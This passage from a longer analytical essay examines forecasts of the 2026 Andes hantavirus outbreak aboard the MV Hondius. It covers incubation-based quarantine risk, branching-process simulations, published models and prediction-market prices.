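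The estimate was still more useful than the raw count. Treating eight as the likely final total would have meant assuming, without evidence, that nobody on the ship was incubating the virus.

### New cases after quarantine begins

Four of the last five patients fell ill after the passengers left the ship at Tenerife on 10 May and went into quarantine. These cases don't show that quarantine failed, because the patients could have been infected before it began. Of people infected on 28 April, only about 15% would have symptoms by 10 May. The rest would fall ill later, even if quarantine stopped all further spread immediately.

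Some of the late cases could have come from much earlier infections. *Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026* (2026) points out that the incubation period is as long as the voyage, so an infection from before boarding might not cause symptoms until near the end of the trip or after it. Someone infected on the day the ship left Ushuaia could have fallen ill as late as 13 May, 42 days later. The French passenger who fell ill on 8 May and the Spanish passenger who fell ill on 11 May were both within that limit.

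The last patient, a second Spanish passenger, developed symptoms on 31 May, 60 days after leaving Argentina, which is too late for an infection from a rodent there. The French site Techno-Science reports in *Hantavirus* that the researchers also established that the patient had been in close and prolonged contact with another patient, so the virus very probably spread from person to person. But 31 May was only 21 days after the passengers left the ship, so the infection could easily have happened aboard.

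The warning signs of continued spread would have been a case in someone who had never been aboard, a passenger falling ill well after 21 June (more than 42 days after leaving the ship), or a second illness in a shared quarantine building about three weeks after the first.

### The 42-day quarantine

WHO described the probability of safe release as 96% after 42 days and 91% after 35. The remaining 4% at day 42 applies only to people who caught the virus. Most contacts didn't, so the chance that a person leaving quarantine on day 42 is infected is below 4%.

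The ship's attack rate provides a starting point. Thirteen of the 182 people on the voyage became cases, or 7.1%. For one person from the ship who still has no symptoms on day 42, the chance of being infected is

$$\frac{0.071 \times 0.04}{0.071 \times 0.04 + 0.929} \approx 0.3\%$$

The numerator is the chance of being infected and still having no symptoms. The denominator adds the chance of never having been infected, so it covers everyone who feels well on day 42. The same calculation for day 35 gives 0.7%, so the sixth week of waiting cuts the risk by more than half, and a seventh would start from a risk well under 1%.

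The risk looks larger for a whole group. For the 169 people from the ship who never became cases, a 0.3% chance each adds up to about 0.5 expected infections after release on day 42, compared with 1.2 after release on day 35. For someone with a starting risk of 1.2%, like that of an ordinary household contact in Chile, the remaining risk at day 42 is about 0.05%.

The figures for the ship are probably too high. They assume that everyone caught the virus at the last possible moment, but many of the infections probably happened in April. A person infected on 28 April had carried the virus for 54 days by 21 June, and fewer than 1% of such people would still be without symptoms. The attack rate also includes people who fell ill before quarantine began. Among the 143 passengers and crew who reached Tenerife, the rate was 3.5% (five cases), and using it halves the remaining risk to about 0.15%.

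Weekly tests lowered it further, because the virus's RNA can appear in blood up to two weeks before symptoms, as van den Berg and colleagues note. A negative result is therefore reassuring near the end of quarantine but means little in the first week. A KLM flight attendant exposed on 25 April tested negative on 8 May, but Tedros, the WHO director-general, warned that "she might turn positive in the future" (Live Science, 2026).

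A shorter quarantine could have missed late cases. Pennisi and colleagues note this risk for 30 days of follow-up. Under the gamma distribution above, 30 days would miss almost one infected person in five. Symptoms can start even after 42 days, since WHO wrote on 8 May that symptoms of hantavirus pulmonary syndrome can appear as late as eight weeks after exposure.

The quarantine also needs a starting date. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) set day 0 at 6 May in its *Rapid Scientific Advice on the management of passengers* (2026), then moved it in a later version to 10 May, the day disembarkation began. Under the earlier date, someone who caught the virus on 10 May would have been released after 38 days instead of 42. About 7% of infected people would still have no symptoms at 38 days, compared with 4% at 42.

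### When silence becomes evidence

*International risk of secondary hantavirus clusters following MV Hondius outbreak*, a preprint from May, warned that the absence of further confirmed cases was hard to interpret because of the long incubation period. Under the gamma distribution, that absence became informative only slowly.

The earlier rough estimate gave a 43% chance of at least one case among people who had never been aboard. Suppose that if there was such a case, it was one person infected on 28 April. If nobody outside the ship fell ill, the 43% should have fallen as follows:

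| Date | Days since 28 April | Chance that someone ashore is infected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 10 | 41% |
| 19 May | 21 | 27% |
| 26 May | 28 | 15% |
| 2 June | 35 | 7% |
| 9 June | 42 | 3% |

The first ten days without a new case barely changed the forecast, but the next 18 lowered it to 15%. If more than one person had been infected, the lack of new cases would have been informative sooner, because all of them would have had to stay well. A real forecast also has to allow a few days for patients to see a doctor and get a test result.

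The opposite mistake is to treat every illness among contacts as a new case. When the flight attendant and a French national were reported to have symptoms, deplatformdisease argued on 9 May that it was much too soon to conclude that the virus had spread beyond the ship. Only about 18% of people infected on 25 April would have fallen ill by 8 May, so most early symptoms were more likely to come from an ordinary infection such as flu.

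An absence of confirmed cases is informative only if someone is looking for them. The ship had no confirmed cases throughout April because nobody had tested for hantavirus. By mid-May, health workers were checking high-risk contacts daily, so an absence of cases was much more informative.

**Declaring the outbreak over.** The final 42-day count started from a person's last risky exposure, which could be later than the day they left the ship. For most high-risk contacts, the count started on 10 May and ended on 21 June. The last quarantine in Canada ended on 26 June, 42 days after 15 May, the day after the Canadian passenger fell ill. One person in the Netherlands who had been in close contact with a confirmed patient stayed in quarantine until 2 July.

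WHO declared the outbreak over that day, while two patients were still in hospital. *Le chef de l'OMS déclare que l'épidémie d'hantavirus liée à un bateau* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that there had been no new cases for more than five weeks. That alone would have been weak evidence, because some infected people take more than five weeks to fall ill, so the declaration also depended on following the known contacts for long enough.

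WHO normally waits 42 days after the last Ebola patient has tested negative or been buried before declaring an outbreak over. This is twice the maximum incubation period of 21 days, and the second 21 days helps catch any chain of transmission that passed through an unidentified case. A similar rule for Andes virus would require 84 days.

Declaring the *Hondius* outbreak over sooner was reasonable because the exposed group was unusually well defined and most of it was in quarantine. The last patient to fall ill ashore before the Tenerife quarantine developed symptoms on 1 May, 62 days before the declaration. Anyone he infected unnoticed that week would almost certainly have fallen ill by July. A missed chain of transmission could still have led to another case, but only if several unlikely things had happened together.

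### Corrections to counts, dates and death rates

A case count can stay the same while the cases in it change. On 12 May, *Outbreak Updates* (2026), from the British travel health service TravelHealthPro, listed 11 cases, nine of them confirmed. A day later it still listed 11, but with eight confirmed and one inconclusive. The inconclusive case, an American, was removed from WHO's list on 15 May, and a Canadian who tested positive the next day was added. On 18 May, TravelHealthPro again listed 11 cases, nine of them confirmed. A forecaster who compared only the 12 and 18 May counts would have missed the new patient.

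Confirmation dates are worse than symptom dates for judging how fast a virus is spreading. Based on the list that van den Berg and colleagues later compiled, confirmed cases on the *Hondius* rose from one on 2 May to eight on 11 May, doubling every three days. At that rate, if each new round of infections took exactly 22 days to show, every patient would have had to infect about 160 others, more than the number of people aboard. The rise mostly reflected laboratories confirming infections in people who had fallen ill in April.

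The same problem arises at the end of the outbreak with the patient on Tristan da Cunha. He fell ill on 28 April, but a laboratory did not confirm his infection until 9 June. A graph of confirmations would show him as a new case 15 days after the previous one, while a graph of first symptoms would place him with the other April patients.

Symptom dates change too. Besides correcting the first man's by three days, investigators moved the German woman's to 23 April from the 28 April in WHO's bulletin of 8 May. If he infected all seven of the next patients, the average serial interval was about 21 days using the dates in the bulletin and 23 using the final ones. (The bulletin gives no exact onset for his wife, so the first figure uses 24 April, when she went ashore with symptoms.)

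Both averages leave out anyone he infected who hadn't fallen ill by 8 May. Intervals measured during an outbreak tend to be too short because the slowest infections haven't yet caused symptoms. The correction to the dates was small, but a forecaster should not have treated either average as exact.

**The case fatality ratio** fell from 38% on 8 May to 23% as survivors were added to the case list, but a ratio calculated during an outbreak can also be too low if some of the known patients die later. Those who died in this outbreak did so only four to nine days after their first symptoms. But the French passenger was still in intensive care on 9 July, and one more death would have raised the ratio to 31%. With only 13 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 54%, so the outbreak provides little evidence of how deadly the virus is in general.

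The choice of denominator can also introduce errors. *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections* gives the fatality ratio as 25% if only the 12 confirmed cases are counted. But the three deaths include the first man, whose case was never confirmed. Excluding him from the deaths as well leaves two deaths among 12 patients, or 17%.

The number of high-risk contacts is 188 in the paper by van den Berg and colleagues and 317 in WHO's final bulletin. The smaller figure covers only the seven countries that reported cases among their own nationals. For the same number of infections, the infection rate among contacts is about 69% higher when calculated with 188 instead of 317.

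Published papers can also repeat outdated figures. *Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship Travel*, a review from July, still includes an inconclusive result that WHO had removed in mid-May, giving 11 cases and a fatality ratio of 27.3%. Someone building a base rate for the next outbreak should therefore check when the data were current as well as when the paper was published.

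## Simulating the outbreak and combining the evidence into a forecast

If each case infects 0.96 people on average, an outbreak might still end at nine cases or at thirty. The average alone doesn't show how likely each total is, so forecasters simulate the outbreak thousands of times and count how often each total occurs.

### A branching process by hand

In a *branching process*, each case infects a random number of people, each of those does the same, and the chain ends when a whole generation infects nobody. Suppose R is 2.12, the estimate for Epuyén before control measures, and k is 0.64, the value that Guo and colleagues estimated from Argentine clusters. The negative binomial distribution then gives these chances for every case:

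| People infected | Chance | Random numbers from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1–39 |
| 1 | 19% | 40–58 |
| 2 | 12% | 59–70 |
| 3 | 8% | 71–78 |
| 4 | 6% | 79–84 |
| 5 or more | 15% | 85–100 |

(The chances are rounded, so they add up to 99%.)

Anyone with a source of random numbers can now simulate an outbreak on paper. Suppose the first number is 74, so the first case infects three people. Those three get the numbers 22, 51 and 8. The people with 22 and 8 infect nobody, and the person with 51 infects one other person. That person's number is 35, so the chain ends there, with five cases.

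To put dates on the cases, the forecaster also draws a serial interval for each infection. If the first case fell ill on 3 April and the three draws are 19, 24 and 27 days, the next three cases fall ill on 22, 27 and 30 April. The forecaster can represent quarantine by lowering R from a chosen date.

A computer repeats the simulation 1,000 times or more. The share of runs that reach, say, 16 cases is the estimated probability that the outbreak will reach 16. With 1,000 runs, a result of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points from chance alone. More runs shrink that margin but don't correct for a wrong value of R.

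### The chance that a chain dies out

One important result needs no simulation. A chain dies out if everyone the first case infects starts a chain that dies out. If *q* is the probability of this, then for the negative binomial distribution

$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

Because the unknown *q* is on both sides of the equation, we solve it by repeated substitution. With R = 2.12 and k = 0.64, putting *q* = 0 on the right gives 39%. Putting each result back in gives 49%, 53% and 55%, and the values settle at 56%. A chain from one case therefore dies out more often than not, even with no control measures and with each case infecting more than two others on average.

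The intermediate values are the probabilities that the chain has ended by each generation of new infections. There is a 39% chance that the first case infects nobody, and a 49% chance that the chain has ended by the second generation. Few chains end later. A chain that still has cases in the second generation has an 86% chance of growing indefinitely if nothing changes.

The share of transmission chains that die out depends heavily on k. With an R of 2.12, 17% die out if the number of people each patient infects varies only by chance, compared with 71% if k is 0.316, the value fitted to the early Epuyén outbreak.

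The chance that transmission dies out also depends on the number of introductions. If five infected people each start a chain with R = 2.12 and k = 0.64, the chance that all five chains die out is 0.56⁵, or about 6%.

When R is below 1, every chain dies out eventually, and the question becomes how large it gets first. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* gives the probability that a chain ends with exactly *i* cases:

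$$h_i = \frac{\Gamma(ki+i-1)}{\Gamma(ki)\,\Gamma(i+1)} \cdot \frac{(R/k)^{i-1}}{(1+R/k)^{ki+i-1}}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For R = 0.24 and k = 0.14, the values from Nishiura and Amemiya, the formula gives a 2.4% chance that one case leads to a cluster of five or more cases.

At such a low R, uneven transmission makes large clusters more likely. Kucharski and Althaus (2015), in *The role of superspreading in Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) transmission*, found that this effect reverses as R approaches 1. A forecaster needs to know R to tell whether a low k, which means highly uneven transmission, raises or lowers the chance of a large cluster.

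### One infectious person in an ordinary population

*Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, published in *Eurosurveillance* on 4 June, simulated what would happen if one infectious person arrived in a population with no immunity. The team used R = 2.12 and k = 0.316, both from Epuyén, and a mean serial interval of 22.8 days. They ran 1,000 simulations of 120 days each, first with no control measures. They then gave each simulated case a fixed probability of being isolated as soon as symptoms began, and assumed that isolated cases infected nobody.

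| Assumption | Fewer than 50 cases after four months | Chain dies out within four months |
|---|---|---|
| R = 2.12, no isolation | about 75% of runs | over 70% |
| R = 2.12, more than half of cases isolated | over 95% | over 90% |
| R = 3.35, no isolation | – | over 60% |
| R = 3.35, more than 70% isolated | over 95% | over 90% |

The paper correctly describes an outbreak of more than 50 cases as unlikely, but a quarter of the simulated outbreaks without isolation did exceed 50. The team attributed the slow growth to the long serial interval, but most of the small outbreaks had probably stayed small because they died out. If over 70% had ended and about 75% were below 50 cases, then few of the small outbreaks were still spreading.

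Isolating a share *p* of cases reduces R to R(1 − *p*), which is below 1 when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/R. This gives thresholds of 53% for R = 2.12 and 70% for R = 3.35, almost exactly where the change occurred in the simulations. For comparison, the team cites estimates that contact tracing early in the COVID pandemic found 31% of cases in Colombia, 53% in Singapore and 98% in a South Korean city. Andes virus should be easier to trace, because most known infections cause obvious illness and health workers have about three weeks to find contacts.

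When isolation starts later, health workers must isolate a larger share of cases to contain the outbreak. If it began 30 days after the first person fell ill, they had to isolate 80% of later cases for a 95% chance of keeping the outbreak below 50 cases. On the *Hondius*, the laboratory result came 29 days after the first symptoms.

These results also depend heavily on superspreading. When the team removed it from the simulations, the share of unmitigated outbreaks that stayed below 50 cases fell from 75% to about 45%.

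The simulations assumed that nobody transmits the virus before symptoms and that isolation is perfect, and both assumptions make control look easier. They also started with one infectious person, whereas several people from the *Hondius* might have carried the virus ashore. If five people each started an uncontrolled chain like those in the study, the chance that every chain would stay below 50 would be 0.75⁵, or 24%. On the other hand, an R of 2.12 is probably much too high for ordinary life. The paper presents the results as scenarios and warns against reading them as predictions.

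### Simulating the ship

Guo and colleagues simulated the *Hondius* outbreak 1,000 times, starting each run with one person who fell ill on 3 April. They varied the initial R between 0.4 and 2.5, used k = 0.64, and lowered R from 2 May, when the United Kingdom notified WHO. After ten weeks, 95% of the runs had produced fewer than 15 cases. They also estimated a 29% chance that transmission would continue after one generation of spread on the ship, compared with 21% for past clusters.

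The real total of 13 falls inside that range but close to the top, probably mainly because of the first patient. He may have infected seven people, and under the model with R = 2.12 and k = 0.64, a patient has only an 8% chance of infecting seven or more.

The simulated runs started from one case, but by 8 May there were eight. To estimate the chance, on that date, of reaching 15 cases, a forecaster should have kept only the runs that had reached about eight by then. If 15% of all runs had reached eight, for example, and 5% of all runs went on to reach 15, the chance would have been one in three rather than 5%.

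Guo and colleagues acknowledge another flaw: they tied control to a calendar date and overlooked the incubation period.

Subedi and colleagues used a different kind of model, in which 149 people moved through stages: susceptible, three stages of incubation, infectious, and recovered or dead. The model assumed that everyone mixed equally with everyone else. They tried four assumptions about who was infected at boarding and ran each 1,000 times until day 45 of the voyage. In the last three, R fell from 2.12 to 0.96 on day 35 (6 May).

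| Infected at boarding | Initial R | 5 or more infections | 13 or more infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person late in incubation | 0.70 | 3.7% | 0% |
| One person already infectious | 2.12 | 42.5% | 7.6% |
| One person late in incubation | 2.12 | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| Two people, one late and one early in incubation | 2.12 | 58.5% | 11.6% |

Simulated outbreaks were most likely to match the observed size, with a probability of 11.6%, when they started with two infected people. But the authors point out that starting with more infected people will nearly always produce bigger outbreaks, so this is weak evidence that two people boarded infected.

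All the percentages in the last column are probably too low. The model has a mean incubation period of 18 days and a mean infectious period of eight, so an average of 26 days passes between one infection and the next. The real interval is about 22 days, so the model simulates too few rounds of transmission in 45 days. It also produces only moderate superspreading (roughly k = 1), so the first patient rarely infects seven people in the simulation.

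In the simulation, introducing control measures on day 35 changed the chance of five or more infections by at most 1.1 percentage points, which is within the random variation between sets of runs. Subedi and colleagues reasonably attribute this to people who were already incubating the virus. But the simulation also stopped only ten days after control began, before somebody infected on day 35 would typically become infectious. The result is therefore little evidence about whether isolation and quarantine prevented cases in June.

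None of these simulations was available on 8 May, and all three were published after the last of the 13 patients had fallen ill, so none counts as a prediction of the ship's total. *Scenario analysis* came out before WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July. Subedi and colleagues used data up to 27 May, but their paper mentions the July declaration, so they finished it after the outcome was known. Guo and colleagues published in October.

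Two preprints also appeared before the declaration. *International risk of secondary hantavirus clusters following MV Hondius outbreak*, from May, used a branching process with different levels of tracing and isolation for each country. It rated the risk of sustained spread as low but found secondary clusters plausible if isolation was imperfect.

*Rapid modelling of the 2026 Andes virus outbreak predicts limited transmissibility*, posted on 3 June, simulated individual contacts on the ship. After allowing for early superspreading, it estimated a 0.6% chance of transmission per close contact. That implied an R of 0.36 on board and 0.19 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.67) in the mainland United Kingdom. These values describe an average case after the early superspreading, so they are less reassuring about another patient like the first man.

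### How many people boarded infected

The models differ in the number of people infected at the start. Guo and colleagues assumed one. Subedi and colleagues got the largest simulated outbreaks with two, but their model fitted the weekly case counts best with three.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of three. It was the highest number the fitting procedure allowed, and the counts favoured it only modestly, raising its probability from 17% before fitting to 34% after.

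It also fits the dates badly. Two of the three people would have boarded late in incubation, and in this model such people fall ill after six days on average. Each would have about a 4% chance of still being well after 20 days. Yet after the first man fell ill on 3 April, nobody else did until 21 April. This scenario could still fit because the procedure compared weekly totals and penalized an extra early case no more than a missing late one.

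The couple could both have caught the virus from rodents before boarding. But for a forecast made on 8 May, how the virus came aboard mattered less than how many people on the ship had caught it in late April.

### More cases among people from the ship

A forecast made on 8 May should start from the eight known cases. Calculations based on the incubation period suggest that one or two people infected by the first man had not yet fallen ill. Five later patients had also been ill aboard, and most of the people they infected would fall ill after 8 May.

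The calculation below treats those five as draws from a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.316 and adds the late cases from the first round. It assumes that quarantine prevents a third round.

| R on the ship | Median further cases | Chance of none | Chance of 8 or more (total of 16 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 2 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.96 | 5 | 3% | 27% |
| 2.12 | 9 | 1% | 59% |

The lowest value of R, 0.24, is the average for all recorded patients. It was the least plausible on a crowded ship, so it should count for less than the others. Giving it half the weight of each other value produces a median of five further cases, a 4% chance of none, and a 35% chance of reaching 16.

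The median matches the real number, but other reasonable choices would have given a different result. Equal weights would have given a median of four, and dropping the lowest R would have given six.

The base rate from past clusters gave a roughly 45% chance of reaching 16 cases. The simulation and the base rate both rely on Epuyén, so they are not independent evidence, and their rough agreement shouldn't make a forecaster much more confident. Averaging them is a sensible compromise and gives about 40%.

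### Infections among people never aboard

On 8 May, the risk to people who had never boarded came from the four patients who had been ill ashore before the laboratory result, and from everyone who was still incubating the virus and would soon go home. The median above suggests that the second group had five people.

With R = 0.24 and k = 0.14, one infected traveller has an 87% chance of infecting nobody. The chance that five travellers infect nobody is

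$$0.87^5 \approx 0.50$$

Isolation should raise the chance that nobody outside catches the virus. If it halves R to 0.12 and leaves k unchanged, the chance rises to about 65%. The chance also depends on how isolation reduces R. If isolation stops half of the travellers from infecting anyone and has no effect on the rest, R also falls by half, but the chance is 71%.

The household estimates from Amemiya and Nishiura (R = 0.13, k = 0.29) give 58%, a rough check for travellers quarantined at home.

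The four patients already ashore had a 57% chance of infecting nobody. Multiplying this by the other group's 65% gives a 37% chance that neither group infected anyone, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one case among people never aboard. The chain-size formula, applied to all nine people, gives a 13% chance of five or more such cases.

Both figures are probably too high because they ignore the prompt isolation of the patient in Switzerland and the single cases that doctors never diagnosed. If doctors missed about two in three single cases, as Kim and Donnelly's later estimate implies, refitting R and k lowers the chance of at least one case to 29% and the chance of five or more to 4%.

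A forecaster who found both versions plausible could have chosen probabilities near the middle, about 45% for one or more cases and 8% for five or more. An infection outside the ship was therefore nearly as likely as not, and a single one would have been weak evidence that the virus had become more dangerous.

### Sustained spread and the chance that the model is wrong

The same model gives implausibly small probabilities for the worst outcomes. With R = 0.24 and k = 0.14, the chance that one traveller starts a chain of 100 or more cases is about one in 35 billion. The few hundred well-documented cases of this virus are too few to justify that much confidence.

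Errors in the parameters alone could substantially change the estimate. If R is at the top of Nishiura and Amemiya's 95% confidence interval for it (0.34) and k is at the bottom of its interval (0.08), the chance rises to about one in 200,000, more than 100,000 times higher.

The same uncertainty about R and k applies to every traveller, so their risks are correlated. Kucharski and Althaus estimated a 0.04% chance that one MERS introduction would lead to 150 or more cases. If introductions were independent, 2,000 of them would have a 55% chance of producing at least one such outbreak. Kucharski and Althaus got 9.3% because they averaged over possible values of R and k, applying each pair of values to all 2,000 introductions.

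The model could also be wrong in ways that no confidence interval covers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a simple way to allow for this. Let X be the bad outcome and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A calculation usually provides only P(X | A). When that is tiny, almost all of the real risk can come from the second term.

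Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into theory, model and calculation. For Andes virus, the model might fail because a mutation had made the virus more contagious, or because earlier investigations had missed a route of transmission. It could also fail because the setting was unlike any in the records. *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* found that the first MERS patient in South Korea's 2015 outbreak infected 30 people, who each infected 4.1 others on average. R fell to 0.2 and then 0.04 in the next two generations. The R of 0.47 that Kucharski and Althaus estimated from earlier clusters would have been far too low for the first month.

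Calculation errors are also common. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Kucharski and Althaus corrected their MERS paper within two months because a typo in their code had produced the wrong values of k.

Suppose a forecaster on 8 May gave a 1% chance that Andes virus could spread ashore with R = 2.12 and k = 0.64. If it could, and nobody intervened, five infected travellers would have a 94% chance of starting at least one lasting chain of transmission. Isolating just over half of cases would stop the spread, but the forecaster might give a 10% chance that health authorities would fail to do that. If the model is wrong and the virus can spread this way, the chance of 100 or more cases ashore is therefore about 10%.

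In the table, the other figures for a wrong model are rougher judgements.

| Outcome | If the model is right (99%) | If it is wrong (1%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more cases in total | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| At least one case among people never aboard | 45% | 95% | 46% |
| Five or more such cases | 8% | 80% | 9% |
| 100 or more such cases | below 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |

Allowing for error in the model barely changes the first three forecasts, but it accounts for nearly all of the probability in the last one. A forecaster should therefore focus on R, k and isolation when estimating the chance of a case outside the ship, and on how the model as a whole could be wrong when estimating the chance of a large epidemic.

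A pandemic would happen only if control failed in many countries, including ones that had been warned. If that is another ten times less likely, the probability of a pandemic is about one in 10,000.

The 1% is a judgement, and the forecast changes in proportion to it. At 0.1%, the chance of 100 or more cases ashore would be one in 10,000, and at 5% it would be one in 200. Leaving the term out would set it at zero, which is also a judgement and a much worse one. The uncertainty mostly raises the estimate because, as Ord and colleagues point out, when a calculated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

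Evidence that doesn't depend on the original model can reduce the term. The first genome, published on 8 May, already made a radically changed virus less likely. In September, Carrascosa-Sàez, Arce and colleagues (2026), in *Andes virus from the 2026 MV Hondius outbreak*, tested whether the virus entered human cells more easily than earlier strains. They put its surface proteins on harmless carrier viruses, which entered human cells no better than carriers with proteins from an older Chilean strain or from the Epuyén virus. This counts against easier entry into cells, but other parts of the genome could still have affected how much virus patients shed. Matching the Epuyén virus is also only limited reassurance, since that virus had spread with an R of about 2 before control measures.

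The people ashore provided a more direct test. If R had been 2.12 there, with the Epuyén k of 0.316, the four patients ill ashore before 2 May would have had about an 8% chance of infecting nobody. With the ordinary values, the chance was 57%. Once enough time had passed for any infections to show, the absence of new cases should have lowered the 1% to about 0.1%. That would cut the forecast for 100 or more cases ashore to roughly one in 10,000. The forecast should not fall to zero, because a virus spreading through infections too mild to notice would also have produced no detected cases.

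## What forecasters and prediction markets said, and how they scored

By mid-May 2026, published estimates of the chance of a hantavirus pandemic ranged from below 1% to 7%, and estimates for a PHEIC ranged from 2% to 23%. The estimates differed partly because forecasters disagreed about the virus, but prediction markets also tend to overstate small probabilities, for reasons largely unrelated to epidemiology.

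### The forecasts made in May

Metaculus, where people forecast without staking money, published its figures on 15 May. It gave a 15% chance that at least five people who had not been aboard would have linked cases by the end of July, and a 2% chance that hantavirus would be declared a PHEIC by the end of 2026. The forecasters reasoned that people usually transmit the virus only after acute symptoms begin, which slows its spread and makes quarantine easier, but that an incubation period of one to eight weeks makes contact tracing and isolation harder. They thought further cases could come from people exposed before quarantine began, such as those who met the passenger who flew while ill, or from lapses like the one at the Dutch hospital.

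Those were sensible places to look, although nobody in either group fell ill. The 15% is slightly higher than the 9% that past clusters imply for 8 May, even though another week had passed without a case ashore. That week was weak evidence because the incubation period is three weeks, so the two figures are reasonably close.

By 11 May, traders on Kalshi (2026), a US prediction market, put the chance of a hantavirus PHEIC at 22.9%, more than ten times the Metaculus figure. One trader later described bidding it down to 8.5%. The 22.9% figure was hard to defend. WHO declared eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2024, about one every two years, which implies roughly a 26% chance of one over *any* disease in the rest of 2026. Traders were giving hantavirus alone nearly that much. Kalshi's price for any new pandemic in 2026 was 17%, down from 19.7% a month earlier, before anyone knew of the virus on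 the *Hondius*.

In a post apparently from about 8 May, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put the chance of a pandemic below 1% and wrote that the outbreak was "on track to self-extinguish within weeks". *Matrice Jacobine's Shortform*, a discussion on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, quotes the post. A blog post of 12 May, *Hantavirus and the next pandemic* (2026), recommended Wildeford's view of the outbreak as a well-grounded one. Predicting that the outbreak would end within weeks was bolder than predicting no pandemic, because an outbreak can fall far short of a pandemic and still go on for months. The bolder prediction was also right, as there were no new cases after 25 May, according to TravelHealthPro.

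One participant in the LessWrong discussion used a checklist of 14 yes-or-no questions about an outbreak, such as whether the virus spreads efficiently and whether an effective treatment exists. Hantavirus scored 4 out of 14, and the participant called it low-risk. That was correct, despite some faulty reasoning. On 8 May, the checklist treated spread between people as rare and contested, but WHO adopted person-to-person spread as its working hypothesis for the ship that same day. The checklist score also isn't a probability, so nobody can measure how wrong it would have been if the virus had spread.

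### The price on Polymarket

Polymarket ran the most heavily traded hantavirus market, on whether there would be a "hantavirus pandemic in 2026". A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. People usually read a "yes" price of 8 cents as an 8% chance. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that trading sets the price, and that expert opinion affects it only through what traders believe.

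The best price record for the first days is Orrery's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (2026), a log with exact times. Later prices come from other Orrery pages, including Orrery's *The market moved*, and from a list of trades in Struct's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?*

| Date | Price of "yes" | Dollars traded in the previous 24 hours | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, first reading | 35 cents | – | Orrery |
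| 6 May | 6 cents | 18,600 | Orrery |
| 7 May, just after midnight GMT | 8 cents | 198,300 | Orrery |
| About 8 May | 10 cents | 542,000 | Orrery |
| About 11 May | 7.3 cents | – | Struct |
| About 18 May | 7 cents | – | Orrery |

The opening price of 35 cents means very little. Nearly four-fifths of the roughly $253,000 traded by early on 7 May had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, so the first prices came from a handful of small trades. Within three days the price had been as low as 3 cents.

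The price was 10 cents around 8 May after falling six points in a day, so it must have been about 16 cents the day before. That was probably 7 May, when the ship's operator disclosed the untraced departures at Saint Helena, and a rise made sense after that news. The price is harder to explain between 11 and 18 May, when it stayed at about 7 cents even though the passengers were in quarantine and nobody ashore had caught the virus.

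### Why it stayed near 7 cents

A trader who was certain on 18 May that there would be no pandemic could buy a "no" share for 93 cents and expect to collect a dollar after 31 December. The profit would be 7 cents, or 7.5% over 227 days, which is about 12% a year.

This is a good return for a safe investment, so the wait alone doesn't explain the price. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should have been willing to pay up to 97.6 cents for "no", which would have pushed "yes" down to 2.4 cents. But few people would consider a share on a cryptocurrency platform as safe as a savings account. When a LessWrong user pointed out that "no" offered a return of about 11%, another replied that they had better opportunities.

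The most a trader should pay for "no" is

$$P_{\text{no}} = \frac{1-p}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

where *p* is the chance that "no" loses for any reason, *r* is the yearly return the trader wants, and *t* is the time until payment in years, here 0.62. If "no" costs more than this, the trader has no reason to buy it, and the "yes" price stops falling. The table shows where it stops.

| Chance that "no" loses | Trader wants 4% a year | Trader wants 8% | Trader wants 12% |
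|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 cents | 4.7 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1% | 3.4 cents | 5.6 cents | 7.7 cents |
| 2% | 4.4 cents | 6.6 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 5% | 7.3 cents | 9.4 cents | 11.5 cents |

A "yes" price of about 7 cents is therefore consistent with a 5% chance if traders are patient, a 2% chance if they want a return of 8% a year, or no chance at all if they want 12%. In all three cases, the price overstates the probability.

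A bet on "no" can also lose because of an odd ruling. Polymarket settles disputes through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and holders of a digital token vote if others challenge it. A trader who puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.1% might still put the chance of a wrong vote at 1%.

Enough people also have to be willing to sell. For every dollar a buyer puts into "yes" at 7 cents, someone else has to put about 13 dollars into "no". Most of the trades Struct lists from about 11 May were for a dollar or two, and the largest was for 52 dollars. On 7 May the biggest holder of "no" had about 55,000 shares, worth some 51,000 dollars at that day's price. That is a lot of money for one person to leave in place until the new year to win about 4,400 dollars.

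Traders could profit from buying "yes" without expecting a pandemic. Someone who bought at 7 cents could sell at 15 if a nurse in Amsterdam tested positive, and the price had already risen that high once after bad news. Buying for this reason was reasonable, but it raised the market's apparent probability of a pandemic.

OutbreakWatch's *Hantavirus prediction markets*, a rough list from about 9 May, puts the chance of a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 at 9% but the chance of any new pandemic at 5%. They can't both be right, because a hantavirus pandemic would be a new pandemic. If the rules matched and both prices were current, someone could have bought "no" on the first and "yes" on the second for 96 cents and been sure of getting back at least a dollar. Apparently a certain profit of 4% by December was too small to attract traders. The list also gives a 4% chance that a laboratory leak would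 be confirmed as the source of the virus by 30 June, though there was no evidence of one.

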